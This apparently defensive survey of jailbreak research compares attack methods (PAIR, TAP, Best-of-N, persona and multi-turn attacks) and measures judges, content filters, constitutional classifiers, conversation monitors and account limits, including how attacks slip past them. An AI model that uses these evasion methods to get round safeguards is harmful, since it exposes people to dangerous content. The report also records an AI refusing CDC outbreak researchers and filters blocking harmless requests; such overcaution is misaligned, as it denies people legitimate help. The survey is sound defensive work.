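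TAP was ahead of Best-of-N at five calls, level with it at 30 and behind it at 100. The same reversal occurred on HarmBench with the smaller Llama model, where TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls and trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100. The gap at 100 calls is only nine requests out of 200, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences at a single number of calls. Still, TAP is the greater threat to a company that stops users after a few suspicious messages, while Best-of-N is the greater threat if the company sets no limit.

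The repetition formula overestimates Best-of-N's results in the table and underestimates PAIR's. Best-of-N reached 38.4% with ten calls, compared with the predicted 62%, and it also improved more slowly than predicted in its original tests. PAIR rose from 0.8% to 29.8% within five calls, although five tries with an unchanged chance of success could have reached 4% at most. Its later prompts must have been much better than its first. PAIR may have improved its prompts in response to refusals, or its opening prompt may have been unusually weak.

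ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly because it does more work before contacting the target. On the smaller Llama model, it reached a 60% success rate with one target call per request, but used about 17 calls to its attacker model. PAIR needed 13 target calls and about seven attacker calls to reach the same rate. The target's provider sees only the target calls, so an attack can make many model calls while the provider sees few of them.

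Success rates were lower on newer models. He and colleagues ran three of these attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 calls per request and GPT-4o as the judge. An answer counted as a success only if it received the highest of five possible scores.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% | 83% |
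| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% | 31% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% | 36% |

The smaller budget and stricter judge can't explain most of ReNeLLM's decline, because it still succeeded on 83% of requests to gpt-oss-120b under the same conditions. TAP, however, did better on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on gpt-oss-120b. A newer model may therefore be better at resisting one kind of attack but not every kind.

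### What the judge accepts

Early studies often searched each answer for standard refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if none appeared. This test is quick and easy to repeat, but it can count an answer as a success even if it doesn't help the attacker.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They judged the results in three ways: by searching for refusal phrases, by using a classifier trained on human preferences, and by having a language model, Qwen3-30B, grade how useful each answer was.

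| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Graded for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first by the first two methods and last by the third. A scoring model selected 50 responses to this attack from Vicuna, one of the target models, and the researchers read them. In 31 responses, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

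Souly and colleagues had run into the same problem two years earlier. A published study reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4, and quoted the start of an apparently dangerous answer. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly vague or incoherent and contained no usable instructions.

No judge in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues was always the strictest. The trained classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while the usefulness grader put its success rate at 37.3%. Without human labels for each answer, we can't tell which was wrong. PAIR also used the usefulness grader's model to choose its prompts, so those prompts may be tuned to that grader.

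The judge made just as much difference when there was no attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged, 100 times each. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, so the success rate was 100% by that measure. It was 80% by the classifier and 50% by the usefulness grader. One researcher read the answers and estimated about 42%, though without a formal standard. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that used words from the request.

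Even 42% is high for a model that had refused all 50 requests when asked once, so this is another case where a single test misses rare failures. Llama 2 is an old model, but this result comes from ordinary settings, whereas Chouldechova and colleagues obtained their 83% at an unusually high temperature.

### Scoring how useful an answer is

StrongREJECT, the scoring method that Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to measure how much an answer would help someone carry out a harmful request. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. If *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* are the two ratings, the score is

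(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8.

A refusal always scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. If the cooking assistant names the sauce's ingredients but gives no quantities, it might get 3 for being specific and 4 for being convincing, for a score of 0.625. Subtracting 2 gives an answer with the lowest ratings a score of 0. DeepInception's harmfulness score of 41.6% on GPT-4 would be about 27% on a scale that also started at zero.

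To check StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 answers. On average, on a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high, the instructions for PAIR's judge scored them 0.15 too high, OpenAI's moderation service scored them 0.16 too low, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 too high. StrongREJECT's typical error on a single answer was 0.08, compared with 0.58 for the search for refusal phrases.

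Better scoring also requires better questions. Of AdvBench's 520 requests, 24 are for bomb-making instructions, so that one subject counts 24 times. StrongREJECT uses 313 requests that leading models refused and whose answers a person could check. It leaves out requests that call for secret knowledge, so anyone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour.

By this stricter standard, most published jailbreaks did poorly. Souly and colleagues tried 37 on GPT-4o, and only two averaged above 0.5. But when they took the best result for each request, the average rose to 0.95. An attacker who can try many weak methods is therefore much more dangerous than the typical score suggests.

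StrongREJECT gives partial credit, so it can also make a model look less safe than a judge that requires full compliance would. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP succeeded on 43% of requests by the strict standard of He and colleagues, but its average StrongREJECT score was 0.58. Even if every success scored 1, the failures must have averaged at least about 0.26, so many of them were probably partial answers.

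*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. The first set held 400 answers, including refusals. The second held 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and tested harder cases, because none was an outright refusal. JADES was the most accurate judge on both, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came next, at 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. For a sauce recipe, these might cover the ingredients, the quantities and the method.

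Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. People had labelled only 73 of the 330 answers as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that never reported a success would have been right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but its other published rates imply that it flagged about 85 answers as successes and was wrong about 30 of them. JADES flagged about 77 and was wrong about ten. Mu ran five of the judges on the same language model, which makes the methods easier to compare, but the results may differ from those of the released versions. The JADES team also created the first set of answers, though a different team created the second.

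A judge's definition of success can matter as much as its accuracy. Chu and colleagues count an answer as a success if it is relevant and either gives some of the requested information or shows a willingness to give it. By that standard, Llama 3 failed on 39% of their 160 forbidden questions without any jailbreak. A company worried about hateful text might reasonably want this broad standard, since the text itself does the harm. For instructions, a better standard is whether someone could use the answer.

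### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

StrongREJECT rates how convincing an answer is, but a convincing answer can be wrong. A sauce recipe with the wrong main spice could get full marks from a judge without access to the original. Testing whether dangerous instructions work is difficult and often unsafe, so researchers have used harmless questions with known answers instead.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, instructed or trained models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then used jailbreaks to make them answer. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses:

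jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

The accuracy when jailbroken includes only questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If the cooking assistant normally gets 90% of recipe questions right and a jailbroken version gets 60%, the tax is one third.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of primary-school mathematics problems. PAIR lowered its accuracy by 91%, to roughly 8%. Telling the model that mathematics was allowed again restored its answers with no loss of accuracy, so the refusal instruction itself did not cause the drop. Some other jailbreaks also reduced accuracy by almost nothing. How often an attack got an answer was only weakly related to how good the answer was.

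The loss of accuracy was smaller in a more realistic test. Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training made it refuse most of them. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26%, depending on the attack. Mathematics may also exaggerate the practical loss, since one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong, whereas a recipe with a small mistake might still work.

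*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports much smaller losses for Anthropic's strongest models. The team applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Across five tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. The table gives both models' accuracy, averaged over the jailbreaks.

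| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory procedures | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

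Most of Opus 4.6's loss in accuracy came from the cloning test. On the other four tests, it lost only about 3.5% of its accuracy on average. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. A stronger model can therefore be more useful to an attacker even after a jailbreak reduces its accuracy.

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which the model has to decode before answering the question. Weaker models often failed to decode them. Role-play and other methods that leave the question readable generally reduced accuracy less, and for Claude Sonnet 4 and stronger models, most of the examples the team highlighted lowered it by less than 10%. Those results are more relevant to persona modulation than the overall averages, which mostly reflect ciphers.

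The two studies disagree about whether better models lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. However, the Anthropic study used only fixed templates, so it did not test PAIR or TAP, which caused some of the largest losses in the earlier work. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. It is therefore unclear how much iterative refinement would harm a current model's answers.

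The Anthropic results also don't show how often these jailbreaks would get a harmful answer, because the questions were harmless and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the company's current filters. But the jailbreak that evaded those filters most reliably lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

Longer tasks may be harder to complete with a jailbreak in place. In an early experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out biology research tasks using tools and helper models. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, and only one lowered it by less than 10%. The team had adapted the jailbreaks to this setting in only one way, so an attacker who put in more effort might lose less performance. They advise developers not to assume that jailbroken answers will be poor when arguing that a model is safe to release.

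## What better model training and content filters stop

Providers have since replaced most of the models tested so far, and the newer ones largely resist the oldest jailbreaks. Luo and Han tried three well-known persona prompts, including DAN, on 100 harmful requests, with five calls allowed for each request. The personas succeeded on 95% to 100% of the requests with Vicuna, an open model from 2023, but on none with GPT-4o and at most 1% with Claude Sonnet 4. Sending the plain request five times worked slightly better on the two newer models, succeeding on 7% of requests with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.

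Luo and Han think providers have trained their models to refuse these fixed personas. The result is weaker evidence about personas written separately for each request, as in the 2023 experiment by Shah and colleagues, because a provider can't collect those in advance.

### What current models refuse

Providers' own tests also show progress. OpenAI reported that in its jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This cut the share of requests not refused by about four fifths. The figures don't cover GPT-6 Astra's November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, or measure how harmful the remaining answers were.

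The security company 0DIN keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and tries them on new models. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is probably too low, because the company lost access to the model partway through testing.

Counting jailbreaks also gives a prompt that unlocks one rude joke the same weight as a prompt that unlocks everything. Anthropic has drafted a framework for grading jailbreak severity, and it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the later Fable 5.1.

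However, Mitra (2026), in *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models and found that newer ones were not always safer. An automated search had a 68.7% success rate against the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

The clearest evidence that models can still be jailbroken comes from longer conversations. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, drawing out information about biological weapons by gradually steering the conversation. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, which appears to come from a broader Cisco test published in May, not from the biology questions.

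*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's May test of 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, which compared single messages with longer conversations. Cisco used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations (SiliconANGLE, *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn*, 2026).

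The models ranked differently on the two tests. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed 34.05% of the single-message tests but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, at 7.89%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a failure rate 55.25 percentage points higher in conversations than in single-message tests. A company that chose its model on single-message results could therefore pick one that does badly with a persistent user.

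### Training the answer instead of the refusal

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decide whether to answer based largely on what the request seems to be for. A persona or an allergy sheet works by changing that impression. OpenAI has partly moved to safe-completion training, which scores the answer itself, regardless of the request's apparent purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes the method.

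During training, each answer gets one score for safety and another for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

An answer that seriously breaks the rules has a safety score near 0, so it earns little reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little for helpfulness. The best-rewarded answer gives as much help as the rules allow. If a customer asks for the secret sauce recipe, the cooking assistant might decline to give it but explain how to thicken a tomato sauce and suggest a published recipe with a similar taste.

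The same scoring applies if the customer asks for a story about an old chef and his apprentice. The model can write the story without the quantities, which still gives a novelist what they wanted. It doesn't have to work out whether the customer is a novelist or a rival restaurant owner.

Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training made answers safer and more helpful, especially when the information requested had both legitimate and harmful uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as giving safer answers with fewer needless refusals. But safe completion is still a trained tendency, so like refusal, it can fail when a prompt differs enough from the training examples.

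Safe completions also make refusal counts a poorer measure of safety. A model trained this way may answer nearly every request without revealing anything dangerous. GPT-4o behaved similarly in the 2025 persona tests, mostly avoiding the harmful content without refusing.

### What a filter sees

A prompt that gets the chat model to play a character doesn't necessarily affect the filters around the model. A filter's place in the system determines how much of the role-play framing it has to handle.

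An input filter has to find the request for the sauce among the twenty lines of the allergy sheet.

An output filter can ignore the persona or story and check only whether the answer contains harmful instructions. If an attack fails and produces only a strange but harmless story, the filter can let it through.

However, a filter that checks only the answer can't detect that "Two spoonfuls, added at the end" gives away part of a secret recipe, because that depends on what the customer asked. Some newer filters therefore check the question and answer together.

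### Ten attacks against six filters

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement most directly in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They paired each of 417 harmful requests from five public test sets with a harmless request on a similar topic. They then collected prompts and answers from ten known attacks on seven chat models and ran six filters over them, including OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI that they used as a filter.

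The table gives results for GPT-4o. "Missed" means that the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

| Attack | Harmful answers, no filter | Llama Guard flagged prompt | Llama Guard flagged answer | Llama Guard missed | OpenAI moderation missed | o3 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 54% | 38% | 25% | 48% | 50% | 4% |
| TAP | 41% | 63% | 21% | 28% | 35% | 2% |
| ReNeLLM | 76% | 90% | 93% | 3% | 39% | 1% |
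| DeepInception | 5% | 88% | 4% | 13% | 26% | 0% |

These miss rates cover all 417 requests, including those the model refused, so a missed attempt did not necessarily produce a harmful answer. OpenAI's moderation service missed 26% of the DeepInception attempts, but only 5% of all DeepInception attempts produced a harmful answer, so at least 21% were missed but harmless.

The share of attempts that were both harmful and undetected can't be larger than the share that were harmful or the share that were undetected. Adding Llama Guard therefore cut ReNeLLM's success rate from 76% to at most 3%. PAIR's success rate with Llama Guard could be anywhere from 2%, if the misses were mostly refusals, to 48%, if nearly all of them were harmful.

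ReNeLLM shows the benefit of checking answers. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 29% of ReNeLLM's prompts but 57% of GPT-4o's answers to them, because the office task disguised the request more than the answer.

An output filter can stop only the harmful answers it recognises. With PAIR, GPT-4 rated 54% of the answers harmful, but the moderation service flagged only 12% of all answers and Llama Guard 25%. Either each filter missed more than half of the harmful answers, or GPT-4 rated some answers harmful that the filters' rules don't cover.

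In the newer test, Llama Guard flagged 88% of the DeepInception prompts but only 4% of the answers, and the judge found only 5% of the answers harmful. These results help explain why Llama Guard let through nearly all of GPT-4's nested fiction in the tests by Li and colleagues, since most of the stories may simply have contained little worth blocking.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical danger of jailbreaks. The first conclusion is better supported than the second.

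Some of the paper's figures are impossible. For example, it reports that the filter PromptGuard flagged 99% of PAIR's prompts to GPT-4o but missed 29% of the attempts. The large differences between filters are probably real, but the small ones may not be.

The attacks were designed to beat the model, not the filter. An attacker who meets a filter can keep trying until something gets through. When Mehrotra and colleagues added Llama Guard to TAP's loop, TAP still got through but needed more queries.

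### When a filter catches everything

Judged only on attacks, PromptGuard was the best filter in the study, flagging 97% to 100% of the prompts from each attack on the two GPT models. Xin and colleagues also ran the filters on the original requests, half harmful and half harmless, without any jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
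| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard also flagged every harmless request, so its near-perfect detection rates don't show whether it can recognise jailbreaks. An assistant behind this filter might never answer an ordinary question.

A filter's detection rate depends heavily on its threshold, the score above which it blocks a message. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) set PromptGuard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat messages, and it caught 86.9% of jailbreaks. The two teams used different harmless messages and possibly different versions of the filter, but choosing a filter clearly requires knowing both its detection rate and its false alarm rate at the same threshold.

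Even a filter with a low false alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it flags a message, because most users ask for nothing harmful. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 messages are harmful. A filter with Llama Guard's rates would catch 96 of them but also flag 5,994 harmless messages, so more than 98% of its alarms would be wrong. If its false alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 6%, it would flag about 100 harmless messages, and roughly half of its alarms would be right.

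The 6% overstates how often the filters would wrongly flag harmless requests in ordinary use, because Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests close to dangerous subjects. For example, the filters flagged requests for a history of bomb technology and a poem about the Holocaust. Over-blocking does the most damage with requests like these, because the people asking are likely to be students, journalists or specialists.

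People fighting an outbreak can ask questions that look much like those of someone hoping to cause one. According to Constantin, Claude recently refused to help researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Providers sometimes accept false alarms deliberately. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cybersecurity, and said its classifiers would continue to block some harmless and borderline requests. These classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Anthropic's Opus 5.

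Cost and speed also matter. In tests by Xin and colleagues, o3 took 7.2 seconds and cost about one cent to check a prompt and its answer, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. Checking a million exchanges a day with o3 would cost about $9,600 and make every user wait. It is better suited to checking exchanges that a cheaper filter has flagged as suspicious.

### Filters built from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) is Anthropic's best-known attempt to get strong protection without these drawbacks. The "constitution" is a list of what is allowed and forbidden within a dangerous subject, such as chemical weapons. A language model uses the list to generate large numbers of example requests and answers, including some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains an input filter and an output filter on these examples. When the rules change,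 the company can generate new examples instead of collecting them from users.

The output filter checks the answer as the chat model writes it and can stop it partway through. Users can therefore still see the text appear word by word.

Anthropic tested the filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. On a sample of real traffic, the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

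Human testers had earlier spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, a single approach that would work for nearly all of a list of forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The usable version was less secure. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

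The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduces the overhead by checking in two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange, partly by reading the chat model's internal activations, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The larger classifier reads the question and answer together, so it can catch harmful answers that look innocuous on their own.

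This arrangement needed one fortieth of the computing power required to run the larger classifier on everything. The refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, human testers found one high-risk weakness.

Automated attacks have since beaten the strongest deployed filters.

The protection is also narrow by design. Anthropic wrote the original rules for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, and newer versions of its classifiers also cover dangerous uses of cybersecurity. Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. These filters were not built to stop a persona from getting a model to write a xenophobic speech, the most successful category in the 2023 persona experiment. A company that wants to block such text in its chat product needs a different filter or has to rely on the model's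 own training.

### Several layers at once

Most developers can't train filters like these, but they can combine open ones. Luo and Han compared 15 defences, individually and then in combination. They measured how much each lowered the success rates of five strong attacks, including ReNeLLM, and how much it reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, output filters lowered attack success far more than additions to the prompt did. The best combination of safety reminders and example refusals lowered attack success by 30.5% and answer quality by 13.9%. Two output filters, Llama Guard and WildGuard, lowered attack success by 83.7% and answer quality by 7.4%. An output filter is therefore the obvious next step for a developer who has added a line to the system prompt asking the model not to play bad characters.

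Luo and Han then tested three combinations on newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. Without the added defences, neither model rejected any of the harmless requests.

| Defences | Fall in attack success, GPT / Gemini | Harmless requests rejected, GPT / Gemini | Change in answer quality, GPT / Gemini |
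|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a prompt reminder and three output filters | 100.0% / 96.3% | 7.6% / 8.0% | +1.4% / −0.5% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 92.3% / 96.1% | 8.0% / 7.2% | −1.9% / −2.5% |
| Two input filters with low memory use | 90.4% / 84.8% | 1.2% / 1.2% | −6.3% / −10.1% |

The falls are relative to each attack's success rate without defences, so a 90% fall would take an attack from 50% to 5%.

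No combination is best on every measure. The low-memory pair rejected the fewest borderline requests, three out of 250, but reduced the quality of ordinary answers the most. A developer who tested only one kind of harmless request could misjudge over-blocking. The safest combination added about two seconds to each answer from a small open model, while the second added half a second and the third added no delay.

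The attacks could involve repeated attempts, which makes this a harder test than sending one fixed prompt. But Luo and Han chose them because they had succeeded against models without defences, and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at a particular defence. A combination of filters also misses any attack that every filter in it misses.

### Reading the whole conversation

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a request spread over several. Someone might ask the cooking assistant how acidic the sauce is, then which herbs suit that acidity, and then how long to cook them. None of these questions is a request for the recipe, but together the answers might nearly reveal it.

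A conversation monitor is meant to catch this by adding up evidence as the conversation goes on. *Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit of defences on six open models, tested one that works like a running total. After message *i*, the monitor calculates a number ℓ*ᵢ*, which is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack and negative if it looks more like ordinary use. The total is

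*Gᵢ* = max(0, *Gᵢ*₋₁ + ℓ*ᵢ*),

and the monitor raises an alarm when *G* reaches a set threshold. The total never falls below zero, so a long innocent start can't build up credit that hides a later attack. If an attack adds a little evidence at each step, this is close to the fastest possible way of detecting it for a given rate of false alarms.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, the monitor was slightly less likely to raise an alarm during a successful jailbreak than during a conversation without one. The paper covers 6,000 four-turn conversations, of which 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of those (87.9%), but it raised one in 523 of the 3,474 conversations that did not end in a jailbreak (15.1%).

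This happened because each message was polite and harmless on its own, so ℓᵢ stayed near its values for ordinary messages and the total never grew. The harmful purpose was visible only when the messages were read together, and the model had usually answered by the time it was clear.

The number of alarms also did not show which models were jailbroken most often. The monitor raised the most alarms on Gemma 4, in 26.8% of conversations, although only 21.0% ended in a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 was jailbroken in 75.7% of conversations, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.7%. As in Cisco's tests, results for single messages poorly predicted results for conversations. Without any defence, both models had refused all 100 single-message attacks, many of which used personas and role-play.

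These figures aren't enough to reject conversation monitoring as a whole. The published method didn't specify how to add up the evidence, so the researchers testing it chose the running total themselves. The method's inventors had reported stopping 93% of attacks on their own test set. Half of the conversations were scored by a simple keyword scorer, which can't recognise a harmful idea expressed in new words, and the audit doesn't separate those results from those of the language model that scored the rest. The false alarm rate may also be too high, since a conversation without a jailbreak could still have been a failed attack that deserved an alarm.

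A monitor that judges the whole transcript may do better than one that adds up scores for separate messages. When Xin and colleagues tested Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, Llama Guard missed only 4% of the attempts on GPT-4o. The finished conversations were explicit enough for an ordinary filter to recognise. A monitor in a live product must stop the conversation before it reaches that point, which is harder.

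A safeguard that reads a whole conversation gives no protection against an attacker who starts a new one for every attempt, as PAIR does. OpenAI says it has made Astra's safeguards better at using context from across conversations.

### Detectors that go out of date

Developers train filters on existing jailbreaks, but attackers keep producing new ones. To measure how quickly this becomes a problem, Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month.

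Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. That is still small, but it is more than 25 times the original rate, and only the prompts people sent to the product would have changed.

Retraining the detector every week largely solved the problem. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. The weekly updates needed no new human labels, because the researchers trained each new version on the labels the previous one had given that week's prompts. This worked as well as having people label everything, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to recognise most of the new ones.

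Self-training depends on an accurate first detector, because later versions inherit some of its mistakes. When people had labelled only the first week of prompts instead of the first month, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while a detector retrained on human labels still caught 99.8%.

The retrained detector also missed most attacks of entirely new kinds. It was tested on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods absent from its training data. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did.

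For such cases, they built a second system that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. If an answer appears harmful, the system replaces the original request in the prompt with each of ten known harmful requests in turn and sends each version to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the rest of the prompt is probably a general-purpose jailbreak. The system caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts.

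On the main data, the second system was less accurate than the retrained detector, catching 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers with a 1% false alarm rate. It also acts only after the model has answered, so it is mainly useful for finding new attacks to add to the detector's training data.

The slow change that made self-training work may partly reflect how the researchers built the data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were sampled from just 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a public website, according to how many votes each prompt had at the time. The team paired these prompts with different harmful requests, but the same wording recurred week after week. They also left out prompts written for a single purpose. Persona modulation and PAIR write new prompts for each request, so a detector may have much less repeated wording to learn from.

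## Account limits, monitoring and verified access

A chat model usually has access to one conversation, while its provider can review everything an account has sent. If someone runs PAIR against the cooking assistant, the provider can see that one account asked about the same sauce forty times and was refused each time. The provider can also see the account's age, payment details and any earlier warnings, and for some users it has checked an identity document. None of this information reaches the model unless the provider adds it to the prompt.

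Some users split their work across conversations because they expect the provider to judge each one separately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. A Russia-based buyer evading trade controls was similarly hard to spot because each request for a price quote or a supplier's address looked mundane. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such splitting is.

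### Limits on messages

A rate limit caps the number of messages an account can send in a given time. Commercial providers set such limits for all customers. Citing the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, He and colleagues add that repeated adversarial queries can also trigger warnings, restricted access or suspension.

A rate limit helps more against some attacks than others. Suppose the cooking assistant accepts 100 messages a day from each customer. Sending Best-of-N's 10,000 altered copies of one request would take 100 days, but PAIR's 90 queries could be sent in one day. A nested prompt that works on the fourth try would take a few minutes. Lowering the limit to ten messages a day would extend PAIR's search to nine days, but it would also cut off a customer planning a dinner party.

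A limit that counts only refused or flagged messages affects ordinary users much less than one that counts every message. It can still restrict a cook who keeps rewording an innocent question about tomato sauce after a refusal, so the company needs a way to review these cases.

### How flags add up

Suppose a monitor flags each jailbreak attempt with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all escape notice is then 0.7^*n*, which is 24% for four attempts and 0.08% for 20. Account controls are therefore most effective against methods that need many queries. In the HarmBench tests by He and colleagues, ReNeLLM averaged about four calls to the target model per request, while PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N averaged between 40 and 48.

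A single flag is weak grounds for suspending anyone, because monitors also flag harmless messages. If the false alarm rate is 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless messages will probably get at least one flag. Suspending only after a third flag spares most of these customers, but it also gives an attacker more attempts.

| When the provider acts | Four attempts escape | Twenty attempts escape | Customer with 1,000 harmless messages gets caught |
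|---|---|---|---|
| At the first flag | 24% | 0.08% | 63% |
| At the third flag | 92% | 3.5% | 8% |

An attacker also needs an attempt to succeed. Suppose the provider blocks the flagged answer and suspends the account at the first flag, and each attempt has a probability *p* of getting a harmful answer. The attacker's chance of getting one before the suspension is

0.7*p* / (0.3 + 0.7*p*).

The attacker succeeds 2.3% of the time if *p* is 1%, and 54% of the time if *p* is 50%. Without monitoring, either attacker would almost certainly succeed after enough tries. Reliable refusals therefore make account controls much more effective.

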